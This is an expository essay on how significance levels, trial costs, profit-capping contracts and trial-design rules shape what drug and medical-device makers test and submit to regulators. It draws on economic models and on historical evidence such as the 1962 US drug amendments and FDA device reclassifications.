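Companies rarely know that a drug is useless. More often they think it has some chance of working, and whether they run a trial reveals something about how large they think that chance is. Bates and colleagues turn this into a limit on the share of false approvals:

1. A company pays for a trial only if it expects at least to break even, so its chance of approval must be at least cost ÷ profit.
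2. The chance that its drug is useless and passes anyway is at most the significance level.
3. The share of false approvals is the second chance divided by the first, so it is at most level × profit ÷ cost.

If the significance level is a quarter of the trial's cost divided by the profit from approval, at most 25% of approvals are false. Their 2023 paper recommends roughly that level, on the grounds that keeping effective drugs from patients usually does more harm than approving ineffective ones. For the $10 million trial and the $1 billion drug, the level would be 0.25%. The 25% limit holds even if companies have poor judgement, provided that as a group they don't lose money on trials, because if more than 25% of approvals were false, there would be too few approvals to pay for all the trials.

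A safety margin below cost ÷ profit is also useful because a small error can have a large effect. In an example from the same paper, a trial costs 1 and approval is worth 100. One company in a hundred has a drug with an 80% chance of working, and the rest know theirs are useless. Just below a level of 1%, only the promising companies run trials, and about 3% of approvals are false. At 1%, the others run trials too, and about 93% of approvals are false. A regulator that slightly underestimated profits could set the level too high and cause this increase.

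Shi and colleagues refine the limit by assuming that useless drugs earn less than effective ones. They show why it isn't enough to deter companies that know their drugs are useless. In one case, a trial costs $200 million, an approved drug earns $800 million if it doesn't work, and $25 billion if it does. A company that knew its drug was useless would not run the trial at any significance level below 25%. Yet at a level of 5%, up to 89% of approvals could be false.

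This is because drugs that are unlikely to work are still worth testing. Suppose a company thinks its drug has a 0.64% chance of working, and the trial is certain to detect it if it does. That chance of earning $25 billion is worth $160 million, and the chance that the drug is useless but passes is worth another $40 million, so the company breaks even. If most applicants were like this one, most approved drugs would be useless. At a significance level of 0.5%, the highest possible share of approvals that are false falls to 39%, and with two successful trials it falls to 7%.

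Shi and colleagues conclude that unsure applicants typically call for a stricter level than cost ÷ profit. Tetenov had found that cost ÷ profit could still protect the regulator from such applicants, in a model where the regulator cares about the size of a product's benefit and the applicant's profit can't rise faster and faster as the product gets better. The 2014 draft gives an example where profit does rise that way. A product has a 10% chance of being good and a 90% chance of being harmful. Approval earns the applicant 10 if the product is good and nothing if it is harmful, and the trial costs 0.5. The applicant expects to gain 0.34 from running the trial, while the regulator expects to lose 0.06. Profit could easily rise this way in a market where a clearly better drug takes most of the sales.

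Companies that dislike risk want better odds before they stake $200 million, so the drugs they test are more likely to work. In the $25 billion case with a significance level of 0.5%, Shi and colleagues find that the highest possible share of false approvals falls from 39% for a company that is indifferent to risk to 30% for a slightly cautious one and 23% for a very cautious one. These figures assume that the company starts with $5 billion.

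A regulator could respond by loosening the significance level, but only if it knew how cautious its applicants were. If it underestimated their caution, it might set a level so strict that even companies with good drugs didn't apply. Caution may also vary between companies in ways that are hard to observe. A start-up has more to lose from a failed trial than a large company, but its investors may own shares in dozens of start-ups and want each of them to take the risk.

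### Limiting profit by the strength of the evidence

To apply the cost/profit rule, the regulator has to know how much the company would profit from approval. The company knows this better than the regulator and has a reason to understate it, because a lower profit would justify a looser significance level. Bates and colleagues propose avoiding this problem with a contract in which the company pays for the trial and the result determines the most it may earn from the product.

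The contract measures evidence with an e-value, a score that can't be negative and that averages at most 1 when the product is useless. The simplest e-value comes from an ordinary test. At a significance level of 5%, a pass scores 20 and a fail scores 0. A useless drug passes one time in twenty, so its average score is 1. The contract lets the company earn up to the cost of the trial multiplied by the score, which is $200 million for a pass in a $10 million trial. A company that knows its drug is useless can't expect to profit from the trial, because it would earn at most $10 million on average, which only covers the trial's cost.

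The company may choose any e-value it likes before the trial, and the regulator only has to check that the score averages no more than 1 for a useless product. Take the effective drug from the earlier example, with a market worth $1 billion:

| Level the company chooses | Limit on profit after a pass | Chance that the effective drug passes | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $200 million | 80% | $160 million |
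| 1% | $1 billion | 56% | $560 million |
| 0.5% | $2 billion, of which the market supplies only $1 billion | 47% | $470 million |

The company does best at 1%, which is exactly cost ÷ profit. Bates and colleagues prove that a company that knows how effective its drug is will choose an all-or-nothing test at the level cost ÷ profit, so the regulator gets the right level without learning the size of the market.

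The contract needs no prior because the average score of a useless product doesn't depend on how many useless products there are. Bates and colleagues also prove the reverse: if a contract lets a useless product earn more on average than its trial costs, the regulator will lose overall when there are enough of these products.

A company with a good drug could usually afford a trial large enough that the limit would not reduce its profits. Strong evidence builds up quickly because the scores of separate patients multiply. In one simulation, the drug's effect is a fifth as large as the random variation between patients, and the typical score grows by about 2% with each patient. It reaches 50 after about 200 patients and 2,000 after about 380.

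Bates and colleagues call the mechanism practical, and the calculations are, but the FDA doesn't limit prices or profits, and a regulator would need new legal powers to do so. It would have to audit the profit from each drug for decades and decide what happens when a company reaches its limit, since patients would suffer if the company stopped selling. It would also need to know the true cost of the trial. A company that reported $20 million for a $10 million trial would double its limit, and useless drugs would become profitable again. An easier version might limit the market instead of the profit, for example by approving a drug for a small group of patients on moderate evidence and for everyone else on stronger evidence.

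*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) works out how such stages could fit together when the company can watch the results come in and stop whenever it likes. With an ordinary test, a company that checks the data repeatedly and stops at the first pass can get a useless product through much more often than the stated level allows. Chugg and colleagues replace the single score with a running one that averages at most 1 for a useless product, no matter when the company stops. The chance that a useless product ever reaches a score of 20 is then at most 1 in 20.

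The regulator can use this to promise rewards at milestones. If a company pays $50 million to start, the regulator could offer $200 million of profit at a score of 20 and a further $8 billion at a score of 200. A company with a useless product can expect at most $10 million from the first reward and $40 million from the second, which together only cover the entry cost. Chugg and colleagues assume that the company pays once and collects further data for free, which isn't true of clinical trials. Bates and colleagues' multi-round version charges for each round but fixes the number of rounds in advance.

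### What counts as a cost

A rule that ties the significance level to the cost of the trial rewards expensive trials. Tetenov describes an extreme case in which applicants know whether their products are good and can choose how much to spend, and good products earn more than bad ones. The regulator then does best to ignore the data and approve anyone who spends as much on the trial as a product with no effect would earn, since only applicants with good products would pay that much. No drug agency would do this, but the example shows that in these models the expense of a trial deters applicants with bad products, whether or not the trial is informative. A regulator that ties the level to cost would do better to use what a competent trial ought to cost than what the applicant spent.

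Repeated trials cause less trouble than they do in ordinary statistics, as long as the company pays the full cost of each one. If one trial of a useless drug loses money on average, so do ten, even if the company needs only one success. But a company that measures ten outcomes in the same trial gets ten chances for little more than the cost of one. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, show that the need for a stricter significance level depends on how costs grow with the number of hypotheses. The regulator should divide the level among the hypotheses if the cost is the same however many the company tests, but no correction is needed if the cost rises in proportion to their number.

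A bluffing company risks other losses besides the cost of the trial. Bates and colleagues note that the FDA may ask for more evidence, insurers may refuse to pay much for a drug that barely passed, patients may sue, and the company's reputation may suffer. All of these reduce the profit from a useless drug. Under the laxest requirement in the FDA table, a company expecting a $10 billion profit would gain $444 million on average by bluffing. If insurers' doubts cut that profit to $800 million, the company would lose about $10 million on average.

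These pressures restrain a company only if someone finds out that the drug doesn't work. That can take years when the drug is on sale and nobody is running a controlled trial, and by then the company may have earned most of its profit. Reputation is also a weak restraint on a start-up with a single drug, because it has no other products to protect and may not plan to apply again.

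## How strictness changes whether applicants test at all

The cost/profit rule relies on the cost of a trial to deter applicants with useless products, but that cost also deters some with good ones. A stricter standard adds to the problem, because applicants must run a bigger trial or accept a lower chance of approval. They may respond with better evidence or drop the project. A looser standard attracts more applicants and gives each less reason to test thoroughly.

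*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models these responses together by letting the applicant choose whether to run a trial and how large to make it. The applicant knows its product's success rate, such as the share of patients who recover. The regulator wants to approve products that beat a known baseline, such as the existing treatment, and announces a significance level. The applicant pays a fixed cost plus an amount per patient, and earns a known sum if the product is approved.

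The table applies this model to three invented products. The baseline success rate is 50%. The strong product succeeds 60% of the time, the weaker one 55%, and the useless one 50%. Approval is worth $200 million, the fixed cost is $50 million, each patient costs $100,000, and a trial must have at least 100 patients.

| Significance level | Strong product: patients tested | Strong product: chance of approval | Weaker product: patients tested | Weaker product: chance of approval | Useless product |
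|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 150 | 97% | 320 | 90% | Breaks even |
| 10% | 235 | 97% | 540 | 85% | Not tested |
| 2.5% | 335 | 96% | 785 | 80% | Not tested |
| 0.5% | 440 | 95% | None | 0% | Not tested |

As the level tightens from 30% to 2.5%, the evidence improves. The maker of the weaker product more than doubles the size of its trial, and its chance of approval falls only from 90% to 80%. At 0.5%, its best trial would need about 1,040 patients and cost $154 million, for an expected return of $149 million, so the maker runs no trial and the regulator gets no evidence about a product that works.

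### The level at which only good products apply

A product exactly at the baseline passes with a probability equal to the significance level, however many patients its maker tests. Extra patients only add cost, so the maker would run the smallest trial allowed, which costs $60 million here. It breaks even at a level of 30%, because 30% of $200 million is $60 million. Hossain and colleagues call this the critical level:

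critical level = cost of the smallest trial ÷ revenue from approval

This applies the cost/profit rule to the cheapest trial the regulator will accept. At the critical level, every product above the baseline is worth testing and none below it is. A stricter level prevents no more false approvals, since nobody is testing bad products, and it loses good ones like the weaker product in the table. A looser level gets more good products approved but also attracts bad ones. The best level is therefore never stricter than the critical one, and is close to it when false approvals do much more harm than false rejections.

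Hossain and colleagues prove that loosening the level never makes good products less likely to pass, even though applicants often respond by shrinking their trials. However, the failure rate among the good products that applicants test can rise. Suppose half of the good products are strong and half are weaker. At a level of 0.5%, applicants test only the strong ones, and 5% fail. At 2.5%, they test both kinds, and 12% fail. A regulator that looked only at completed trials might think the change had backfired, although many more good products had won approval.

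The result depends on applicants knowing exactly how good their products are. Shi and colleagues showed that when applicants are unsure, false approvals can be common even below the cost/profit level. A stricter level then prevents some of them, but the regulator has to weigh that gain against the loss of good products.

### Would a cancer drug justify a looser level?

Hossain and colleagues estimate the critical level for several kinds of drug from public data. For cancer drugs, using a median fixed cost of $648 million and lifetime revenue of about $5 billion, they find a critical level between 0.1 and 0.2. They argue that a level in that range would approve no more ineffective drugs than the usual 0.05 and lose fewer effective ones. They find that 0.05 is about right for a drug with median revenue.

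The critical level of 13% comes mostly from the fixed cost, since $648 million divided by $5 billion is already 13%. But the $648 million includes research and development, and by the time a company decides on a pivotal trial, it has spent much of that money and can't get it back, so only the cost of the remaining trial counts. With the average Phase 3 cost that Tetenov used, $119 million, the critical level falls to 2.4%. With the $50 million that Bates and colleagues assumed for a bluffing company, it falls to 1%.

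Another simplification instead makes the figures too low, because the model counts all revenue as gain and ignores the cost of making and selling the drug. If that cost took half of the $5 billion, the two lower figures would double to 4.8% and 2%, still far below the proposed range.

The comparison with current practice is also too favourable. The model's test is one-sided, so its level should be compared with 0.025, not 0.05. If an applicant has to succeed in two such trials, the combined level is about 0.0006. The calibration therefore doesn't show that the FDA's standard matches the economics of a typical drug, and it is a poor reason to accept a level of 0.1 or 0.2 in a pivotal trial.

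Research costs still matter for the earlier decision of whether to begin a research programme. A company has to expect to recover the whole $648 million, and a stricter final standard makes that less likely. But the company doesn't yet know whether the drug will work, so its decision can't separate good drugs from bad ones as it does in the model. A standard strict enough to stop companies from gambling on a failed drug late in development may also stop them from starting some good programmes years earlier. The model can't show this conflict because it combines the two decisions into one.

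### Drug development after the 1962 amendments

The most debated evidence on participation comes from the 1962 US drug amendments. They required proof of effectiveness for the first time and ended the rule that a drug could go on sale if the FDA didn't object in time.

Applicants did submit more material. *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (Seidman, 1977) quotes an account of the drug company Parke-Davis, whose applications grew from 27 pages for one product in 1938 to 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968. Page counts are a poor measure of quality, but the law did require controlled studies, whereas companies had often relied on doctors' testimonials before.

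There were also far fewer new drugs. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year reaching the US market between 1951 and 1962, and 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970. To estimate how many there would have been without the 1962 amendments, Peltzman used 1948–62 data to fit a model that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted about 41 a year after 1962, so Peltzman attributed the whole decline to the amendments.

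Having fewer new drugs would be welcome if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if exaggerated claims had fooled doctors, they would gradually stop prescribing the drugs. But the compounds introduced in 1960–62 had the same average market share, 8.3%, four years after launch as one year after. Peltzman concluded that little money had been wasted on ineffective drugs, and that the law cost consumers a net $330–400 million a year, roughly equivalent to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

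This test depends on doctors' ability to learn which drugs work. Seidman points out that doctors generally learn little from experience without large controlled experiments, and at Senate hearings in 1973 Peltzman's critics argued that doctors often prescribed badly. Peltzman had some evidence that doctors learn, since 16 drugs from 1960–62 that experts rated as ineffective or poor value lost market share at about 13% a year. That doesn't show that doctors would also notice a drug with a small benefit, or one that did nothing for an illness that often clears up by itself.

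The expert ratings are less clear than Peltzman's conclusion. They came from the American Medical Association, and Peltzman deliberately counted doubtful cases against the drugs. Of 80 compounds from 1960–62, 20% were ineffective or poor value, compared with about 10% of 94 compounds from 1964–70. Peltzman did not consider the difference statistically strong enough to conclude that ineffective drugs had become less common, but with so few drugs, the data can't rule out that the law halved the share that were ineffective. Still, most drugs in both periods counted as effective, so the fall of more than half in the total number of new drugs probably removed many good ones.

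The FDA told the 1973 hearings that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962 and that the number of important new drugs had held steady for 22 years. Peltzman's model accounted for the earlier decline. He replied to the second point that the agency's criteria for importance were subjective and that an unpublished version of its own list showed a significant change.

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, raised the more serious objection that Peltzman had attributed to the law everything his model could not explain. Researchers might have been running out of easy discoveries, companies might have become more cautious after thalidomide, and better safety science might have made testing more expensive even without the law. Those changes should also have affected Britain, which did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. They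 therefore used Britain as a control and compared the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research in the two countries.

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, that measure fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Grabowski and colleagues estimated that regulation had raised the cost of each new American drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, more than a third of the total increase. The comparison probably understates the effect, because British companies also developed drugs for the American market and Britain introduced its own safety reviews in 1963. But it includes only two years of British data from before the law, and other differences between the countries could explain some of the gap.

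Together, these studies make it likely that the amendments reduced the number of new drugs, though by less than Peltzman thought. They can't separate the effect of the evidence standard from that of slower reviews, which lengthened from about seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. They also concern a change from requiring no proof of effectiveness to setting a demanding standard, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if a regulator moved a significance level from 2.5% to 1%.

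### Medical devices and lighter requirements

Medical devices provide more cases to compare, because the FDA sorts them into three classes and sometimes moves a type of device from one to another. Class III devices generally need clinical evidence. For most Class II devices, makers need only show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and most Class I devices need no review. In a survey of mostly young companies, dealing with the FDA cost an average of $75 million for the strictest route and $24 million for the middle one.

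Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied 12 device types that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. Rogers compared changes in these types with changes in similar types that stayed in the same class, and checked that the groups had followed similar trends before the move. Patents and device submissions rose by roughly 140–340% relative to the comparison groups. The number of first-time entrants to the device business rose by 600%, although from a base of only one per device type every ten years.

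This is better evidence of cause than a comparison of one country before and after a law, and it supports the claim that a cheaper route attracts applicants. The response was largest among companies with the least experience of the FDA. But some of the early rise came from existing products, including devices already sold in Europe, rather than from new research.

The safety results after these moves are uncertain. Rogers found no consistent change in serious incidents, but the preferred comparison suggested a rise in hospitalisations. Fiedler, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, described the incident results in an earlier version of the paper as having "mixed signs, somewhat noisy". Rogers could link only three of the 12 device types to medical procedures, too few to adjust for how often doctors used the devices.

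After moves from Class II to Class I, by contrast, hospitalisations fell by 61–71%. Rogers attributes this mainly to companies losing a legal defence against lawsuits from injured patients. Safety did not change in a later round of deregulation, where companies had no such defence to lose. This supports the explanation, so the improvement can't be credited to lighter review alone.

The FDA chose device types that it considered safe enough for lighter rules, so the results don't apply to devices in general. Incident reports measure harm rather than benefit, so an ineffective device that injures nobody would look like a success in these data, as would a patent for it.

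Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, studied another burden of strict approval, the added delay for the first company to bring a new kind of high-risk device to the FDA. These companies spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in review than later entrants. Stern estimates that such a delay adds more than 7% to the cost of bringing the device to market. This gives companies a reason to wait for someone else to go first, but comparing early and late entrants doesn't show how many companies decided not to apply.

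Stricter testing also helps doctors learn which devices are worth using, a benefit that counts of applicants leave out. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town compared American and European device rules and found patterns consistent with buyers learning more from the stricter American tests. In their economic model, which weighs this learning against higher entry costs and delay, American policy was indistinguishable from the best one, and Europe would have gained from more testing. These results depend on the model, but they are a good reason not to treat every lost applicant as a net loss.

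### When a product can be sold without a trial

AI medical devices show how little clinical testing may happen when approval doesn't require it. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and a database of medical papers for each AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward from the start. Twelve had posted results, and three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

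Companies may have tested some of the other devices, since a search of public records can miss trials under a different product name and tests that companies sent only to the FDA. Some devices, such as software that measures an organ on a scan, may need evidence of accuracy more than a trial of survival. Still, three out of 1,357 is so few that missed records are unlikely to change the overall conclusion.

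The cause is harder to determine. Lunde blames clearance based on similarity to earlier devices, along with poor financial incentives and the difficulty of running trials in several hospitals. A lax standard would produce this pattern, but the count doesn't compare these devices with similar ones that faced a stricter rule, so it can't show how many companies would have run a trial if the FDA had required one and how many would have abandoned the product.

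### Paying for evidence instead of lowering the standard

If a strict standard is deterring good applicants, the regulator can lower it, or someone can make the required evidence more profitable to produce. Suppose the level in the opening example is 0.5%. The maker of the weaker product then expects to lose $5 million on a trial, so it doesn't run one. If a public body paid $10 million of the trial's cost, the maker would expect to gain about $5 million. A $10 million bonus on approval would also make the trial worth running, but the maker would expect to gain only $2 million, because it would collect the bonus about three-quarters of the time.

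Neither payment would attract a useless product in this example. Its maker stays away as long as:

subsidy + level × (profit + bonus) < cost of the smallest trial

With the $10 million subsidy, the left side is $11 million and the right side is $60 million. A subsidy that covered the whole cost would remove the deterrent, since a company could then gamble on any product for free. A bonus paid on approval is safer in this respect because useless products are rarely approved, but it doesn't help a small company that can't raise the money for the trial.

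Compared with a lower standard, these payments have the drawback that the maker of the strong product would take the $10 million too, because the regulator can't easily tell the two makers apart. That maker would have run the trial without the payment.

Whether a subsidy is worthwhile depends on what the stricter standard achieves. Suppose the maker of the weaker product thinks there is a 10% chance that it is useless. At a significance level of 2.5%, the maker still expects to profit from a trial, but at 0.5% it needs a subsidy of about $20 million. Over 500 trials, the stricter level would prevent one false approval and reject about 30 more good products, at a cost of $10 billion in subsidies. The 2.5% level is clearly better here. Subsidies make more sense for evidence that companies have little reason to produce at any significance level, such as long-term follow-up or tests in neglected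 groups of patients.

Governments can pay in several ways, and each suits different products:

- **Exclusivity** keeps competitors off the market for longer. The United States, for example, offers six extra months to companies that carry out requested studies of a drug in children, even if the drug turns out not to work in them. Patients and insurers pay through higher prices, and the reward depends on sales. Six months is worth $500 million in revenue for a drug that sells $1 billion a year, but only $10 million for one that sells $20 million.
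- **Priority review vouchers** entitle a company to a faster FDA review of another drug. The company can sell the voucher, so a drug with a tiny market can still earn a large reward. The agency has to find the staff for the faster review, and a voucher awarded on approval pays nothing for a well-run trial that fails.
- **Shared trial costs** help before the result is known, which matters most to small companies. They also suit evidence that benefits several companies, such as the first trial of a new kind of device. The public bears part of the loss if the product fails, so the funder needs some say over which trials are worth running.

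Payment works less well when a company can already sell its product without a trial. The maker of a cleared AI device might refuse even a free trial, because a bad result could reduce its sales. The reward would have to cover that risk as well as the cost of the trial. An insurer could offer such a reward by paying more for devices with good trial results, and a regulator could offer one by allowing broader medical claims only for those devices.

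## Regulating the design of the test or only its result

A regulator that wants better evidence can pay for it, as in the last examples, or refuse to consider tests that lack certain features. For the heart-failure drug, it could use three kinds of rule:

- A **result rule** sets what the trial has to show, such as a benefit that a useless drug would reach no more than 2.5% of the time. The applicant designs the trial as it likes.
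- A **design rule** sets how the applicant runs the trial. It might require a placebo group, random assignment and enough patients for 80% power.
- A **combined rule** sets both.

### What a significance level leaves open

With a 10% prior, a significance level of 0.025 and 80% power, 22% of approved drugs did not work in the earlier example. If power drops to 30%, useless drugs pass as often as before but far fewer effective ones do, so the share of false approvals nearly doubles:

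0.0225 ÷ (0.0225 + 0.03) = 43%

A regulator that checks only whether the result reached 0.025 would treat the two trials alike.

Low power also exaggerates the measured benefit. A trial with 30% power has about a quarter as many patients as one with 80% power, and its estimate is so imprecise that it passes only if the measured effect is at least 1.4 times the true one. On average, trials that pass at 30% power overstate the effect by about 80%, compared with 12% at 80% power. Doctors would then be weighing the drug's side effects against a badly inflated estimate of its benefit.

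Researchers often run weak studies when nobody stops them. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016) reports that studies in psychology and related fields had an average statistical power of 24% to detect small effects, with no sign of improvement since a well-known 1962 appeal for larger studies. Drug companies have more reason than academic researchers to avoid weak trials, however, because they can lose a billion-dollar market when a trial fails.

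### When an applicant prefers the weaker trial

A weak trial makes sense for the applicant when adding patients would cost more than the extra chance of approval is worth. Suppose a trial costs $10 million to set up, the patients for a full-size trial with 80% power cost another $40 million, and the applicant thinks its drug has a 10% chance of working. The table shows the trial size that earns the applicant the most.

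| Value of approval | Size of trial the applicant chooses | Power | Share of false approvals | If the regulator requires 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $420 million | 26% of full size | 30% | 43% | No trial |
| $600 million | 65% of full size | 61% | 27% | Full-size trial |
| $1 billion | About full size | 80% | 22% | Full-size trial |

The design rule is unnecessary for the applicant with $1 billion at stake. The applicant with $600 million at stake runs a better trial because of the rule, which costs it $3 million on average. The applicant with $420 million at stake drops out, because it would lose about $7 million on average from a full-size trial.

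Losing that last applicant may not matter much. Out of 1,000 such drugs, the weak trials would have led the regulator to approve 30 that work and 22 or 23 that don't. If the harm from a false approval is over a third greater than the benefit from a correct one, patients are better off without those trials.

A minimum trial size also deters bluffing. If the smallest permitted trial costs $50 million instead of $10 million, testing a useless drug is profitable only if approval is worth more than $2 billion, rather than $400 million.

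Some applicants who are confident in their product run a more informative trial to set themselves apart. Jiang (2024), in *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender*, finds that this choice depends on whether good or bad results cost more to obtain. Confident applicants run more informative trials when bad results cost more, as they may in a drug trial because the company has to treat patients who don't recover. When good results cost much more, applicants with different prospects may all run the same test, and the regulator can learn less than if applicants had no private information.

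A power requirement also has to specify the size of the effect the trial must be able to detect. Otherwise, an applicant can assume an effect twice as large as the real one and claim 80% power with a quarter of the patients the trial needs. In that case, 44% of approvals would be false.

### What US law requires of a drug trial

The main US rule on the design of drug trials is FDA's *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (21 CFR 314.126). It lists seven features that the agency considers when deciding whether a study can support a claim of effectiveness.

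| Feature | What the rule asks for | What the applicant still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Aims and planned analysis | A clear statement of objectives and a summary of the analysis | The objectives and the method of analysis |
| Control | A valid comparison that measures the drug's effect | A placebo, another dose, no treatment, an effective treatment or past patients |
| Patients | Assurance that they have the disease or, for prevention, are at risk of it | Which of these patients to enrol, and how many |
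| Assignment to groups | A method that minimises bias, ordinarily randomisation | Whether to balance the groups by factors such as age |
| Protection against bias | Adequate measures covering patients, observers and analysts | The measures, such as hiding who receives the drug |
| Outcome | Well-defined and reliable methods of assessment | What to measure |
| Analysis of results | An adequate assessment of the drug's effects, including whether the groups were comparable | The statistical methods |

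The rule limits some of these choices. It usually reserves comparisons with past patients for special cases, such as diseases with high and predictable mortality or drugs with obvious effects, like general anaesthetics. It also bars approval based only on uncontrolled studies, though such studies can support controlled ones. But if the protocol doesn't describe the analysis, the rule lets the applicant explain in its report how it selected the methods.

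The rule doesn't specify a sample size, power or significance level, though the protocol should state whether the sample size is set in advance or depends on interim results. The closest thing to a power requirement applies to trials meant to show that a new drug is similar to an existing one. Reports of these trials should assess whether the study could have detected a difference, because a weak test can make different drugs look alike.

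The emphasis on bias makes sense. A reviewer can see from the results that a trial was small, because the estimate has a wide margin of error. A rule about results can allow for this, for example by requiring the data to rule out a trivial benefit. Bias from a poor control group or from patients who guess their treatment may not be visible in the results, so a stricter significance level doesn't fix it.

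The agency can enforce the rule before and after a trial. It can put a Phase 2 or 3 trial on hold if the plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives", according to FDA's *new drug antibiotic and biologic drug product regulations part 3*. After the trial, it can refuse approval for lack of adequate and well-controlled studies. A company that requests a hearing to contest a refusal over effectiveness has to rely on studies that meet the rule's "precise requirements", according to FDA's *new drug and antibiotic regulations part 4*.

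The FDA's 2026 draft guidance says that a single highly persuasive trial should have "sufficient power to convincingly demonstrate an effect", but gives no figure. It also warns that a large trial can detect a benefit too small to matter to patients. With four times as many patients, a trial has the same power to detect an effect half as large. A regulator that requires large trials therefore also has to set the minimum benefit it will accept.

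### Setting a floor on information

A regulator could require the whole test to be at least as informative as some benchmark, instead of listing features it must have. Augias and Uhe (2025), in *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals*, study how an applicant responds to such a requirement. In the case they analyse, the applicant's payoff rises slowly with the product's expected quality, then steeply, then levels off. This could happen if the applicant isn't sure what quality the regulator will demand.

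Without a floor, the applicant's best test reveals the exact quality of products below a certain cutoff and gives all products above it the same result. Augias and Uhe prove that a higher floor raises this cutoff, so the test reveals the exact quality of more products.

A simpler case with a known cutoff shows why this helps the regulator. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the regulator approves a product if its expected quality is at least 70. The applicant's best test passes everything above 40, because those products average exactly 70. Half of the approved products fall below 70, and the regulator gains nothing on average. Now suppose the regulator requires a test at least as informative as one that separates products above 50 from those below. The applicant's best test then passes everything above 50. Approvals fall from 60% to 50% of products, but the average quality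 of approved products rises to 75, so the regulator gains.

Tests are free in this model, so a higher minimum standard never deters an applicant from applying. Real trials are also hard to rank on one scale, since one may have more patients and another a longer follow-up.

Adusumilli and Vemulapati (2026), in *Designing persuasive experiments*, propose that the regulator accept any test design whose expected benefit to society reaches a set minimum, such as the benefit expected from a conventional trial. The regulator wouldn't need to know the applicant's costs or profits.

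Suppose again that the prior is 10% and that a false approval does as much harm as a correct one does good. The expected benefit of the full-size trial is 0.08 − 0.0225 = 0.0575 per drug. Two other trials give the same benefit: one with 70% power and a level of 1.4%, which takes 5% fewer patients, and one with 90% power and a level of 3.6%, which takes 21% more. The regulator would accept any of the three, and the applicant would choose the one that suited it best.

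The savings are larger if the trial can stop early when the results are clear. Using priors based on past clinical trials, Adusumilli and Vemulapati estimate that their designs need over 48% fewer patients on average than conventional trials with the same expected benefit, which would save a company nearly $6 million. However, the regulator and the applicant have to agree on a prior for this calculation, and the applicant has reason to argue for one that makes a cheap design look good enough.

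### When the regulator doesn't know what tests are possible

A regulator can require the best test available only if it knows which tests the applicant can run. Min (2023), in *Screening for experiments*, studies a case where the applicant knows this but the regulator doesn't. The regulator commits to a rule that depends on both the test and its result, and often can't get both the best tests and the best decisions. Min finds that the optimal rule either accepts some poor decisions on the results to get better tests or accepts poorer tests to make better decisions, depending on which tests each type of applicant can run.

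Suppose a large firm can afford either a $50 million full-size trial or a $20.5 million trial with 30% power, while a small firm can afford only the cheaper one. Approval is worth $550 million to each. The large firm expects to gain $8.4 million from the cheaper trial and $6.4 million from the full-size one, so it runs the cheaper one. If the regulator refused one in ten drugs that passed the cheaper trial, the expected gain from that trial would fall to $5.5 million, and the large firm would switch to the full-size trial.

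The small firm would still apply, but the regulator would refuse some drugs that probably work. If benefit and harm are equal, the regulator gains about 67 times as much from each large firm that switches as it loses on each small one. The ratio is so high because the weak trial was worth little to the regulator.

In *Screening for Choice Sets*, Gan and Li (2026) consider an applicant that can run a more accurate test than it admits. An accurate test can reduce the applicant's chance of approval. The table assumes that 30% of products are good and that the test is equally accurate for good and bad products.

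| Accuracy of the test | Chance that a product passes | Good products among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 42% | 50% |
| 75% | 40% | 56% |
| 90% | 34% | 79% |

If the regulator approves whenever a product is at least 50% likely to be good, an applicant who could run a 90% accurate test does better by running a 70% accurate one, and the regulator then gains nothing on average.

Gan and Li solve this by keeping the 50% minimum and capping the probability of approval. If the cap is 36%, the regulator approves the most convincing results first and stops when the design's expected approval rate reaches the cap. It would approve nine in ten products that passed the 75% accurate test. The applicant with the 90% accurate test could make it slightly less strict, so that 36% of products passed, and 75% of those would still be good. Every applicant that can meet the minimum gets the same chance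 of approval, so none gains by hiding a better test.

But no applicant gains by revealing one either. Gan and Li assume that an applicant with nothing to gain either way chooses the test the regulator prefers. If the better test cost even slightly more, the applicant would have a reason to choose the worse one. Refusing one in ten passing products at random would also be hard to defend in public. When results are measured on a fine scale, the regulator could avoid random refusals by setting a stricter cutoff for less accurate tests.

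Both approaches require the regulator to turn down products that look worth approving. Wittbrodt and Yoder (2025), in *Delegating Experiments*, assume the regulator can't commit to doing that and can only restrict which trials it will accept. They prove that it should offer a menu of protocols instead of a single one. A more confident applicant chooses a protocol that makes approval depend more on whether the drug works, so the choice reveals something about the applicant's early results. The drawback is that every applicant except the most confident runs either a trial that misses too many good drugs or an uninformative one.

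### The costs of each approach

To regulate a test's design, the regulator has to know which design features matter for each disease, and it may get them wrong for a new kind of product. Regulating only the result requires less expertise, but someone still has to judge whether the measured outcome means anything for patients.

Detailed design rules can also make methods harder to update. Section 314.126 mostly avoids this by stating purposes, such as minimising bias, and leaving the means open. Its text hasn't changed since 2002, yet the FDA's 2026 draft allows for trials that adapt as results come in and for Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with a prior. The agency can also waive any of the seven criteria for a particular study. This flexibility makes it harder for an applicant to know whether its design will satisfy the reviewers than it would be under a standard test procedure.

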